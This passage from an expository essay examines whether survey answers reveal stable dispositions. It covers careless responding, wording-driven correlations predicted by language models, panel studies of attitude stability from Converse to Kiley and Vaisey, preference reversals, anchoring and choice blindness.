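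Careless answering can create correlations as well as weaken them, as Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) show in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*. It was long considered harmless, on the assumption that it only adds noise and so weakens correlations. Most people report few symptoms of a mental disorder, so their scores cluster near the bottom of the scale. Someone who ticks boxes at random will usually score well above them. If the same person also pays no attention to a later task, they will appear in the data to have many symptoms and perform badly.

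In one online study, 386 people filled out several questionnaires on symptoms and motivation, then learned by trial and error which of three options paid off most often. Each questionnaire contained an item that no attentive person should endorse. (An example from this kind of research is the claim to have competed in the 1917 Summer Olympics, which never took place.) These items flagged 22% of participants as careless, while only 7% performed at chance level in the task. On a scale for hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, the careless participants averaged 10.2 and the others 3.9. Excluding the careless participants reduced the share above the clinical threshold from 13% to 4%.

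Before any exclusions, symptoms of depression correlated with many measures of learning. Excluding people who performed at chance left this pattern largely unchanged, but excluding those who failed the questionnaire checks removed the correlations for depression. The smaller sample doesn't explain this, because removing the same number of people at random had much less effect. In most simulations, larger samples produced more false positives, because the bias stays the same while the correlation needed for statistical significance gets smaller.

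A second study, with 393 people and a harder task, again produced spurious correlations, but this time excluding people based on either the task or the questionnaires alone was enough to remove the correlations. Depressed people may be more careless, in which case the checks would exclude real patients. In a small comparison, patients with depression failed the checks in 10 of 45 sessions and healthy people in 6 of 20. This doesn't support the concern, but there is too little data to rule it out.

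A scale can be internally consistent even when participants answer carelessly. Cronbach's alpha was lower among careless participants on most of the questionnaires, but on the hypomania scale it was .84 for both careless and careful participants.

### What the wording predicts

Even an attentive and honest person with no habitual way of answering will give related answers to related questions. Anyone who says today is Monday will also say tomorrow is Tuesday. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) use this example in *Predicting Survey Responses* to argue that many correlations in surveys follow from the meaning of the items, so researchers could have predicted them before asking anybody.

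To test this, they calculated how similar in meaning the items of several questionnaires were, using two kinds of algorithm. One learned which words occur in similar contexts from newspaper articles, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a lexical database that linguists had compiled. They then checked how far these similarities accounted for the correlations in four Norwegian samples. The right column adds information about which scale each item belongs to.

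| Sample | Questionnaire | Variation in correlations explained by similarity | With scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 finance employees | Leadership of their supervisor | 79% | 86% |
| 255 staff of a research agency | Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
| 981 armed forces employees | Leadership, job satisfaction, work outcomes | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% | not given |

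The respondents answered in Norwegian and the algorithms analyzed English text, so accidental similarities of phrasing can't explain the result. Similarity in meaning also predicted correlations between scales meant to measure a cause and its effect, such as a manager's leadership and the employees' own effort. If these results hold, some findings about how good leadership motivates people may mainly reflect what people mean by "good leadership".

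These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Arnulf and colleagues fitted their equations to the same correlations they were explaining. The algorithms couldn't recognise negation, so the researchers set the direction of the relation themselves for two scales that describe poor leadership. They chose correctly for 255 of the 264 negative correlations in the first sample, but they relied on theory and common sense to do so. They also emphasise that, with scale membership added, the predicted averages for each pair of scales were identical to the observed ones, but a regression with a separate term for each pair of scales always produces that match.

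The personality questionnaire looks like a clear exception. Arnulf and colleagues attribute this to such questionnaires being built from items that cover a wide range of content, but a later study suggests that weak algorithms were at least partly responsible. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) started with a language model that represents each sentence as a point in a space of meanings. At first it rated "I am the life of the party" as about equally similar to "I make friends easily" and "I keep in the background". They trained it on pairs of sentences that contradict each other, and then on about 74,000 pairs of questionnaire items whose correlations in human data were known. In a pilot on personality and related items that the model had not seen, its predictions correlated at .71 with the correlations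 found in human data.

The main test used new questionnaires from several areas of psychology. Hommel and Arslan recorded the model's predictions for 246 items before collecting answers from Americans online. Their planned rules for excluding careless respondents would have left only 136 people, so they relaxed the rules and kept 387, which made little difference to the results. Across 30,135 pairs of items, the correlation between predicted and observed correlations was .59, after allowing for sampling error. For whole scales it was .84, so the wording accounted for about 71% of the variation in how scales correlate. Before its special training, the model had reached only .33 for items.

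Accuracy also varied with the subject: without the allowance for sampling error, it was .75 among items about work and .34 among items about attitudes. Hommel and Arslan point out that attitude items correlate less with each other, which leaves less to predict. Attitudes may also correlate for historical and political reasons that are hard to infer from the items' wording.

This leaves dispositions to explain at least the level of people's answers. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* makes clear that the theory predicts how items relate to each other, not how high anyone scores. We can't predict from the wording whether the woman in the German panel will tick 7 or 3, but once she has ticked 7, we may be able to predict roughly how she will answer ten similar questions. Someone who chose her first answer on a whim and then tried to be consistent could therefore produce the same correlations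 as someone with a settled appetite for risk.

Words may be related in meaning partly because the traits they describe go together. People have long talked about each other, and their vocabulary may have come to reflect what they noticed. Personality psychologists have relied on a version of this idea, the lexical hypothesis, which holds that important characteristics are more likely to have a word of their own. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* recovered part of the usual structure of personality from how language models handle adjectives, without any questionnaire answers, though neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

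Some results suggest that the models' predictions depend on more than synonyms. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 816 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and had the models complete nine other questionnaires as each person would. The correlations between scales in the models' answers accounted for more than 89% of the variation in the correlations in the human answers, much more than similarity of meaning did. The improvement Hommel and Arslan got by training their model on human data also suggests that more than meaning is involved. Their model needs only the text of the items to make predictions, but it had first learned from tens of thousands of correlations how people tend to answer.

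This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the correlations are evidence of underlying dispositions. A model can learn from human data how traits go together or how people think they go together, and its questionnaire answers would look alike either way. Still, some correlations are better evidence than others. A correlation between "worry a lot" and "often feel anxious" is weak evidence because the phrases mean nearly the same thing. If worriers also turned out to sleep badly or avoid parties, that would be harder to explain by the meanings of the words.

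### Remedies and their limits

If every measure of a trait is a self-report questionnaire, anything that affects how people fill in questionnaires can be mistaken for the trait. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix addresses this by comparing measurements of several traits, each measured by several methods. Suppose people rate their own tidiness and appetite for risk, and a friend rates them on both too. As before, the traits are unrelated, and each score loads .70 on its trait and .50 on a habit of the rater.

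| | Risk, self | Tidiness, self | Risk, friend | Tidiness, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, self | 1 | | | |
| Tidiness, self | .25 | 1 | | |
| Risk, friend | .49 | 0 | 1 | |
| Tidiness, friend | 0 | .49 | .25 | 1 |

The two values of .49 are evidence of convergent validity, the agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. The two values of .25 come from the raters' habits, and psychologists call this kind of variation method variance. A questionnaire does well if measurements of one trait by different methods correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. Someone with only the self-ratings would see the .25 but couldn't tell where it came from.

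The matrix works only to the extent that its methods differ. A friend may have heard the respondent's stories of daring and believed them, so the two could agree even if the stories are untrue. Friends also see people only in some settings and have to guess at private matters. A friend asked about someone's satisfaction with life may judge mostly by the person's job and marriage. So when a friend and the respondent disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

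Ratings by others do not remove the effects of wording either, because a friend understands the items in the same way as the respondent. Arnulf and colleagues found that similarity of meaning between items predicted correlations best among finance employees, who were rating their supervisors rather than themselves. A record of behaviour is a better second method for removing these effects than another person's questionnaire.

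Survey researchers sometimes use a list experiment to reduce social desirability bias. They randomly assign respondents to two groups. One group sees three harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I have cheated on my taxes." If the averages are 1.40 and 1.60, about 20% of people have cheated. If only 8% admit it when asked directly, the difference suggests that many people conceal it.

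Because nobody has to confess, the researchers don't learn who has cheated. A list experiment can show that a group's direct answers are biased, but it can't correct any one person's score. It is also imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the counts, the estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Respondents to whom all four statements apply would still reveal their cheating by answering truthfully, and may report a lower count to avoid that.

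Comparing groups raises a further problem, because the same answer may correspond to different levels of a disposition in each. Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire relates to the latent variable in the same way in every group. To test it, researchers add an intercept τ, the expected answer of someone at the zero point of the factor:

answer = τ + λF + error

Researchers first check that the same items go with the same factors in each group, then that the loadings are equal, and then that the intercepts are equal. Suppose people in one country answer a risk item one point higher than equally daring people in another, perhaps because the translation of "risk" sounds more like "adventure". If the loadings are equal, researchers can still compare how the trait relates to age or income. But because the intercepts differ, comparing the two countries' averages would be misleading.

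Such tests detect items that behave differently from the rest. If people in one country score higher on every item by the same amount, and all items have equal loadings, the model will fit well and the whole shift will appear as a difference in the trait. The tests also can't establish that the factor is a disposition. Arnulf and colleagues suggest that, where wording determines the correlations, finding the same structure in two cultures may show only that the translations were accurate.

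## Whether answers persist over months and years

Answers that persist for years are better evidence of a disposition than answers that repeat within a month, because over years moods pass and people forget what they said in the last interview. To test for persistence, researchers use panels, in which they ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, or waves.

### Converse's panel

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of American voters whom the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center had interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, such as whether the United States should give economic help to poorer countries, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any policy.

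Converse was more interested in the finding that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been a worse guide, because four years leave more room for change than two. People often gave different answers from one interview to the next, but the differences didn't accumulate.

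He explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion on an issue and give it every time, and everyone else answers at random. On that model, 13 in 20 means that about 30% of people have an opinion, since those 30% plus the half of the other 70% who match by chance make 65%.

To test the model, Converse chose a question remote from most people's lives, whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. On his model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not have correlated with their 1960 answers. Those who didn't switch were a mixture of people with opinions and people who had picked the same side twice by chance, and he predicted a correlation of .47 for this group. The observed correlations were .004 for those who switched and .49 for those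 who didn't. Other issues fitted the model less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from Converse, who concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) recount. He estimated that less than 20% had a real opinion on private enterprise.

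The close fit is less decisive than it looks. Suppose each of 1,000 people leans to one side and takes that side with a probability of 75% in every interview. If we count only which side people take, we cannot tell this population apart from one in which 250 people have fixed opinions and 750 answer at random.

| | 250 fixed, 750 random | All 1,000 lean one way |
|---|---|---|
| People who switch sides between the first two waves | 375 | 375 |
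| Share of switchers who repeat their second answer in the third wave | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the other 625 who give the same answer again | 70% | 70% |

So Converse's test is good evidence that few people had permanently changed their minds. It is much weaker evidence that the unstable respondents had no opinion, because people who had a real leaning but expressed it imperfectly would produce the same pattern.

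Converse had better evidence for non-attitudes in another part of the interviews. People who had brought up an issue without being asked about it gave substantially more stable answers on that issue, and their stability began to approach that of party loyalty. The same question seemed to be reliable for people who cared about the issue and unreliable for others.

### Vague questions or missing opinions

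Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the panel and attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions. If a question is vague and none of the options quite matches a person's view, someone with a settled opinion may choose different options in different years. Achen estimated the size of this error and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He also noted that Converse had reworded the questions before asking politicians, because the simple versions were so hard to answer.

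If Converse was right, the error should be concentrated among people who know or care little about politics. Achen tested whether respondents' characteristics predicted how much error their answers contained, and found only slight differences. He acknowledges that this was hard to measure, because he had to estimate each person's error from very few answers. But he thought his conclusion would hold even if the differences were much larger than he had estimated.

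Later evidence partly supports Converse on this point. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, found that older respondents and those with less schooling gave the least reliable reports of their attitudes. This is evidence that unreliability depends partly on the respondent and not only on the question. It doesn't prove that these people lacked opinions, since they may have had more trouble with the wording.

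In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder instead averaged people's answers to many questions in the same broad area, so that random errors would partly cancel. They argued that, measured this way, most of the public has stable policy opinions. The averages were also more closely related to voting than answers to single questions were. In Ansolabehere's analysis of the 1992 and 1996 presidential elections, scales that averaged answers on economic issues had coefficients of .33 and .52, while those for the separate questions averaged .09 and .07. Part of that gap is expected, because questions entered together split an effect that is assigned to a single scale when the scale is used instead.

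The greater stability of averaged answers is strong evidence that single questions are noisy. But it doesn't settle whether most people have opinions, because a population like the one Converse described would also produce stable averages. Suppose 30% of people are consistent liberals or conservatives who answer ten questions without error, while the other 70% toss a coin for each. Answers to the same question in two waves would correlate at .30, and averages of all ten would correlate at .81, even though most people have no opinions. The coin-tossers' averages bunch near the middle of the scale, so the correlation mainly reflects the consistent minority. To answer Converse, researchers would need to show that averages are also stable among the people who follow politics least.

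A stable average can also hide unstable opinions on individual questions. A voter may lean towards more government spending all her life without ever forming a view about public housing.

### Separating error from change

Zaller and Feldman note that researchers can't distinguish real change in attitudes from random fluctuation with only two waves of a survey. If answers from 2020 and 2022 correlate at .50, it could be that nobody has changed and half the variation is error, or that there is no error and many people have changed. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how a third wave can help separate the two.

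Suppose the answers have the same reliability in every wave, and let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true scores in waves 1 and 2. This is their stability, which differs from the observed correlation r₁₂ because the answers contain error in both waves:

r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂  
r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

Suppose also that change works like a chain, so that once we know people's true positions in wave 2, their positions in wave 1 tell us nothing more about wave 3. The stability over the whole period is then s₁₂ × s₂₃, and

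r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

The stabilities follow in the same way, with s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃ and s₂₃ = r₁₃ / r₁₂. The result depends on how far the correlation falls when the interval doubles.

| r₁₂ and r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability between adjacent waves |
|---|---|---|---|
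| .50 | .50 | .50 | 1.00 |
| .50 | .45 | .56 | .90 |
| .50 | .25 | 1.00 | .50 |

If r₁₃ is .45, the correlation hardly falls over the longer interval, so most of the inconsistency between adjacent waves is measurement error. If r₁₃ is .25, the answers contain no error, and people's positions relative to one another are changing. When all three correlations are equal, as Converse found, the formula gives perfect stability, which is why Achen could interpret the same data so differently from Converse.

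The estimates are sensitive to small differences in the correlations. With a thousand respondents, r₁₃ has a margin of error of about .05. Even if we knew the other two correlations exactly, an observed r₁₃ of .45 would be compatible with a stability from .80 to 1.00.

The method also assumes that errors in different waves are unrelated. Suppose nobody changes and the reliability is .50, so all three correlations should be .50. If some respondents remember what they said two years ago but not what they said four years ago, r₁₂ and r₂₃ might rise to .55. The formula then gives a reliability of .61 and a stability of .91, so memory makes people who haven't changed look as if they had.

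The assumption of equal reliability can fail too. Achen's related model instead assumes that the amount of error is constant, but he discusses a reason to doubt this. Someone who strongly agrees can only err towards the middle of the scale, so the amount of error depends on how many people have extreme opinions. When he merged the response options into three, which should have made the problem worse, he got almost the same results.

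Because of the chain assumption, the formula can count a real but temporary change in opinion as error. A man who loses his job shortly before wave 2 may become gloomy about the economy and recover by wave 3. The formula counts his gloom as error because it didn't affect his wave 3 answer, even though he reported it accurately in wave 2.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how people's answers develop. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and events move their answers away from it only temporarily:

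answer now = baseline + temporary influences

In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, and whatever has happened since then stays in it:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

If people update, their second answer is the best predictor of their third, and the first adds nothing. In the settled dispositions model, the first two answers predict the third equally well, because each is the same baseline plus a temporary disturbance. To compare the two models, Kiley and Vaisey estimated the second answer's share of the predictive weight. A share of .5 indicates settled dispositions, and a higher share indicates some updating.

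They applied this to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using panels of people interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 items. The other 108 showed some, but for most items the weight was only between .5 and .6.

One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered this question three times, 257 switched between the first two waves. If all of them had only temporarily departed from a baseline, about half, or 129, should have kept their new answer in the third wave. In fact 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people as showing lasting change, which is less than 1% of the sample. The true number is probably about twice that, because some of the people who really changed are already among the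 expected 129. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 split evenly, 147 would keep their new answer, as observed. Those 37 people are still only 1.6% of the sample.

The exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, which showed lasting change in a period when leading politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. Party membership and church attendance also showed lasting change, perhaps because a new congregation or a public commitment makes it harder to drift back. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of updating disappeared among people over 30. But of the 22 items with a fairly consistent age difference, eight showed more updating among older people.

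Sometimes an answer changes because the thing the question refers to has changed, not the person. Confidence in the executive branch had a weight of .95 in the panel where Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two waves, but only .57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. A lifelong Democrat might report little confidence in 2008 and a great deal in 2010 without any change in her political dispositions.

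"Settled" is also a misleading word for some of these results, because a person who answers at random every time, like Converse's coin-tossers, varies around a fixed baseline and so counts as settled. Kiley and Vaisey separately measured how well earlier answers predicted later ones, and found people much more consistent about abortion than about government spending on particular programmes. When they combined related items into scales, answers became more consistent but showed no more updating, as we would expect if most of the variation between waves is noise.

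The same researchers repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They fitted the models to all three answers, rather than only the third, and analysed each panel separately. Across 536 combinations of item and panel, settled dispositions fitted better in 71% and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so a change in the answer tends to last.

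### Longer panels

Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from five countries, some of which followed people for decades. His model gave each person a starting level and a personal trend, so that someone could slowly become more or less religious. This model was the best fit for 297 of 428 measures, and a model of settled dispositions was the best fit for 112. Kiley and Vaisey's version of active updating was not the best fit for any.

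The changes behind this apparent reversal were small, averaging about .07 standard deviations per decade. On the German risk item, which has a standard deviation of 2.4, that would be about a sixth of a point in ten years. Lersch concludes that lasting changes within people are small relative to the stable differences between them. The dispute was partly about whether any detectable change counts as evidence against settled dispositions, and a longer panel with more people will detect smaller changes.

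*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) therefore examines how much people change instead of whether they change. It fits Lersch's model to 609 items from seven panels and divides the variation in answers into three parts.

| Source of variation | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70% |
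| Lasting change within people | 3–8% |
| Temporary fluctuation and error | 22–37% |

The share of variation attributed to stable differences is probably somewhat too high for people who took part in only a few waves, because the researchers estimated each person's level from the same answers that level then helps to explain. Correcting this would mostly move variation from stable differences to fluctuation, and lasting change would remain the smallest part.

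Lasting change mattered most for questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders, and least for questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. One item, which asks whether the government should do more to solve problems or leave them to private business, closely resembles the question Converse chose for his test. Half a century later, 37% of the variation in answers to this item was fluctuation, and there was almost no lasting change.

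For more than 80% of the items in the American survey, lasting change also made up a smaller share of the systematic variation among college graduates than among other people. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may help settle people's views instead of making them more open to new information, though people who go to college may already have differed from those who don't.

None of these panels can show when people formed their baselines. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that most answers reflect dispositions developed before adulthood, but their data cover only four years of each person's life. Someone who changed her mind at 40 and joined the panel at 60 would look as settled as someone who had held the same view since childhood.

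### Rank order, averages and individual profiles

Schwartz's values are supposed to guide people across many situations, so we might expect them to last longer than opinions on particular policies. But researchers can mean several things when they call people's values stable.

Rank-order stability means that people keep their positions relative to each other. It doesn't change when the whole group shifts together, as with the March and April answers to the risk item. The ranking can also change while the average stays the same, as can happen when half the group moves up two points and the other half moves down two.

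A population's average views can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Support for both gay marriage and legal marijuana grew in the United States. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their views on gay marriage, while the shift on marijuana came mainly from younger generations replacing older ones.

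For the same reason, we can't infer how people change by comparing age groups. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* reports on a survey of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75, who rated how much they identified with principles such as being creative or respecting authority. Each person answered only once. If 70-year-olds care more about tradition than 20-year-olds do, they may have become more traditional with age, or they may have grown up when most people were more traditional.

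Stability within one person, by contrast, concerns whether she keeps the same priorities among her own values. Suppose a woman rates security 6, tradition 5, achievement 3 and stimulation 2 at age 30, and rates them 5, 6, 2 and 3 at age 50. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is .80, which suggests that her priorities have hardly changed.

But much of that correlation may reflect what people generally value. Suppose the average ratings are 5, 5, 3 and 3 at both ages. At 30, she differs from the average by +1 on security and −1 on stimulation. At 50, she differs by +1 on tradition and −1 on achievement. The two sets of differences have a correlation of zero. Her priorities are still close to the average, but nothing that distinguished her from other people at 30 has lasted. A researcher who wants to know whether her answers reveal her own dispositions should look at these differences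 as well as the .80 correlation.

### What else can persist

Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that the fixed baseline in their model combines a person's disposition with any constant bias in how that person answers. Someone who avoids the ends of every scale will do so in each wave, and no panel is long enough to distinguish this habit from moderate opinions.

Researchers can rule out some answering habits as the cause of stable answers by comparing questions. Achen thought it unlikely that a tendency to agree explained the stability he found, because people had to agree with one civil rights question and disagree with the other to give liberal answers to both, and these two questions were still among the most strongly correlated after he corrected for error. His argument doesn't rule out a wish to appear tolerant, which would push people towards the liberal answer on both.

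Respondents may also try to be consistent with what they said before. Kiley and Vaisey point out that this should produce very consistent answers and no updating. It therefore can't explain why people's answers to many items fluctuated, but it could explain some of the steadiest answers.

A stable self-image, like that of the cautious man who thinks of himself as a daredevil, is harder to rule out because it may be sincere. His answers do reveal something lasting, namely how he sees himself. Lack of information can also keep answers stable. Achen cites Lance Bennett's argument that uninformed citizens may hold stable opinions because they know little and respond to the same political symbols year after year.

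Finally, people's answers may stay the same because their circumstances do. Most panel members probably have much the same friends, work and newspapers from one wave to the next. A woman who gives the same answers about religion for twenty years may have a deep conviction, or she may have spent those years in a congregation where everyone agrees with her. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations only if she moved away.

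## When the question creates the preference

Panels record only what people say when asked, so they can't show whether a person had a preference before the first interview. Many decision researchers think people often construct a preference while answering, instead of revealing one they already held. Slovic (1995) describes this view in *The Construction of Preference*, and John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson also argued for it. Schwarz makes a similar claim about attitudes, but much of the evidence about preferences comes from choices with real money at stake, so it can't be dismissed as talk without consequences.

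### Preference reversals

Consider two bets that are worth almost the same on average.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 90% | $9 | $8.10 |
| Riskier bet | 20% | $40 | $8.00 |

Suppose a woman chooses the safer of two bets. Later she says she would sell the safer bet for no less than $8 and the riskier one for no less than $11.

No single ranking yields both answers. Her prices imply that the riskier bet is worth as much to her as $11 in cash, and the safer bet as much as $8. Since she would rather have $11 than $8, she should prefer the riskier bet, but she chose the safer one. If ≻ means "is better than" and ~ means "is exactly as good as", her answers amount to

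safer bet ≻ riskier bet ~ $11 ≻ $8 ~ safer bet

which makes the safer bet better than itself. If she acted on all these answers, a trader could exploit her. She would swap a riskier bet for a safer one, sell the safer one for $8, and buy the riskier one back for $11. She would then have the bet she started with and $3 less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments in which people chose between pairs of bets like these and later bid for each bet separately. People who had chosen the safer bet often bid more for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, but not far enough. Suppose they make only 90% of the necessary adjustment. For the riskier bet they should come down by $32, from $40 to $8,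 but they stop at $11.20. For the safer bet they should come down by only 90 cents, from $9 to $8.10, and they stop at $8.19. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences it less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic set out to produce the reversals. They had already found that prizes mainly determine the prices people put on bets, while probabilities mainly influence which bets they choose, so they reasoned that they could design pairs in which people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the reversals also appeared when they later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with experienced gamblers playing for real money.

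Neither answer is obviously the true one. A researcher who looked at the woman's choice would call her cautious, while one who looked at her price of $11 for a bet worth $8 would call her a risk-taker.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

The price people will pay can also depend on something unrelated to the product. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, so either could lead to a real purchase.

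Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the correlation between the students' numbers and their offers ranged from .32 to .52. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product was better without knowing how much it was worth to them.

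Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. If a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine, she will be undecided when offered it at $25, and may say yes for no good reason. To be consistent with that answer, she must then value the better wine at more than $25 too, and any maximum price she states for either bottle must be above $25.

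In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then stated nine times how much they would need to be paid to hear the noise for various durations. The average was about 40 cents in the first group and 60 cents in the second, although everyone had already heard the noise and had seen the same range of possible payments. Across their experiments, Ariely and colleagues found that valuations were sensitive to differences in quality or quantity and that the effect of the starting number didn't fade with experience.

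The size of these effects is uncertain. The study had only 55 students, so the 95% confidence interval for its highest correlation, .52, runs from about .29 to .69. Anchoring effects on prices have often been smaller in later replications.

Even a modest effect is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between answers as a sign of a disposition. The digits correlated at .52 with offers for the keyboard and .42 with offers for the trackball, which by itself would make the two offers correlate at about .21. A researcher who didn't know about the digits might find a common factor in the students' offers and call it generosity. The offers would be coherent, and might be repeatable if the students remembered them, but part of their coherence would come from a number the experimenter had introduced. Consistency among a person's answers is therefore not evidence that she had a preference before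 giving the first one.

### Choice blindness

We would expect people with firm preferences to notice when someone attributes the opposite preference to them. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs, so some participants had to justify choosing a face they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers named this choice blindness.

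Faces are a weak test because a person may have no opinion about a stranger's face beyond the choice itself. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, therefore used a paper survey of moral opinions, covering both general principles and dilemmas in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse two of each participant's answers, then asked participants to explain their positions. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said.

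The percentage of people who miss at least one change sounds more dramatic than the percentage of changes missed. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered three of each participant's answers. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, but 72% of participants missed at least one. If everyone had an independent 39% chance of missing each alteration, we would expect 77% of people to miss at least one, so the 72% figure adds little to the 61% figure.

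People may also have forgotten what they answered. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, a study in which 88 people noticed 40.5% of the changes to their ratings, argues that forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect. Forgetting would also matter less for moral opinions than for faces, because someone with a settled view on a moral question can read the statement and see that she disagrees with it, even if she doesn't remember which box she ticked.

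A more serious objection is that people notice the swaps and say nothing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10% of the swaps when they happened, but the detection rate was above 50% when the researchers included what they said afterwards. With hindsight, some may have claimed to notice swaps they had missed. Wu also mentions recent measurements of people's pupils that suggest some covert detection. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, an Argentine study of political opinions, participants who noticed a discrepancy thought it was their own mistake, and others may have been too embarrassed to mention one.

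In the same study, participants noticed 40% of 131 altered answers, but nobody who had named a presidential candidate at the start had changed their mind by the end. Other experiments found lasting effects. Wu cites one in which reversed answers shifted people's voting intentions, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to like the option they wrongly believe they chose. In such cases the experiment has created a preference, and a later survey could record it as the person's own.

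### Wrong about the reasons

The fluent justifications in these experiments fit a 1977 claim by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and, as Wu recounts, preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they talked instead about nonexistent differences between the stockings.

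This is a demanding test of introspection, because the influence of position shows up only across many shoppers' choices, and each shopper saw only her own. She may have accurately reported what she was thinking, such as that the last pair felt smoother, without being able to know that it felt smoother because it was last. Asking her why she chose it also invites her to produce a reason, even if she would rather have said she had none.

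Self-reports of values and preferences depend more on people being right about what they prefer than on their being right about why. A man can be wrong about why he dislikes flying and still be right that he dislikes it. Nisbett and Wilson's argument is most damaging to self-reports when researchers ask people for explanations, or when people work out what they prefer from the reasons they can think of.

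### What a real but noisy preference can explain

Defenders of stable preferences can reply that people have real preferences but express them with error, and that such error can produce preference reversals. Suppose a woman prefers the safer of two bets but chooses it only 80% of the time. Pricing the bets is harder, and she prices the safer one higher only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, she will choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher in .80 × .40, or 32%, of trials. She will do the opposite in .20 × .60, or 12%. Most of her reversals go in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted, although her underlying ranking never changes.

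But if errors are as likely to raise a price as to lower it, they can lead someone who prefers the safer bet to price the riskier one higher up to half the time, though not more often. Someone who usually chooses the safer bet and also usually prices the riskier one higher must be weighing the bets differently in the two tasks. Random error also can't explain why a student's offer for a keyboard should depend on her social security number. The findings that the constructed view explains best are the effects of starting numbers and people's justifications for positions they never took.

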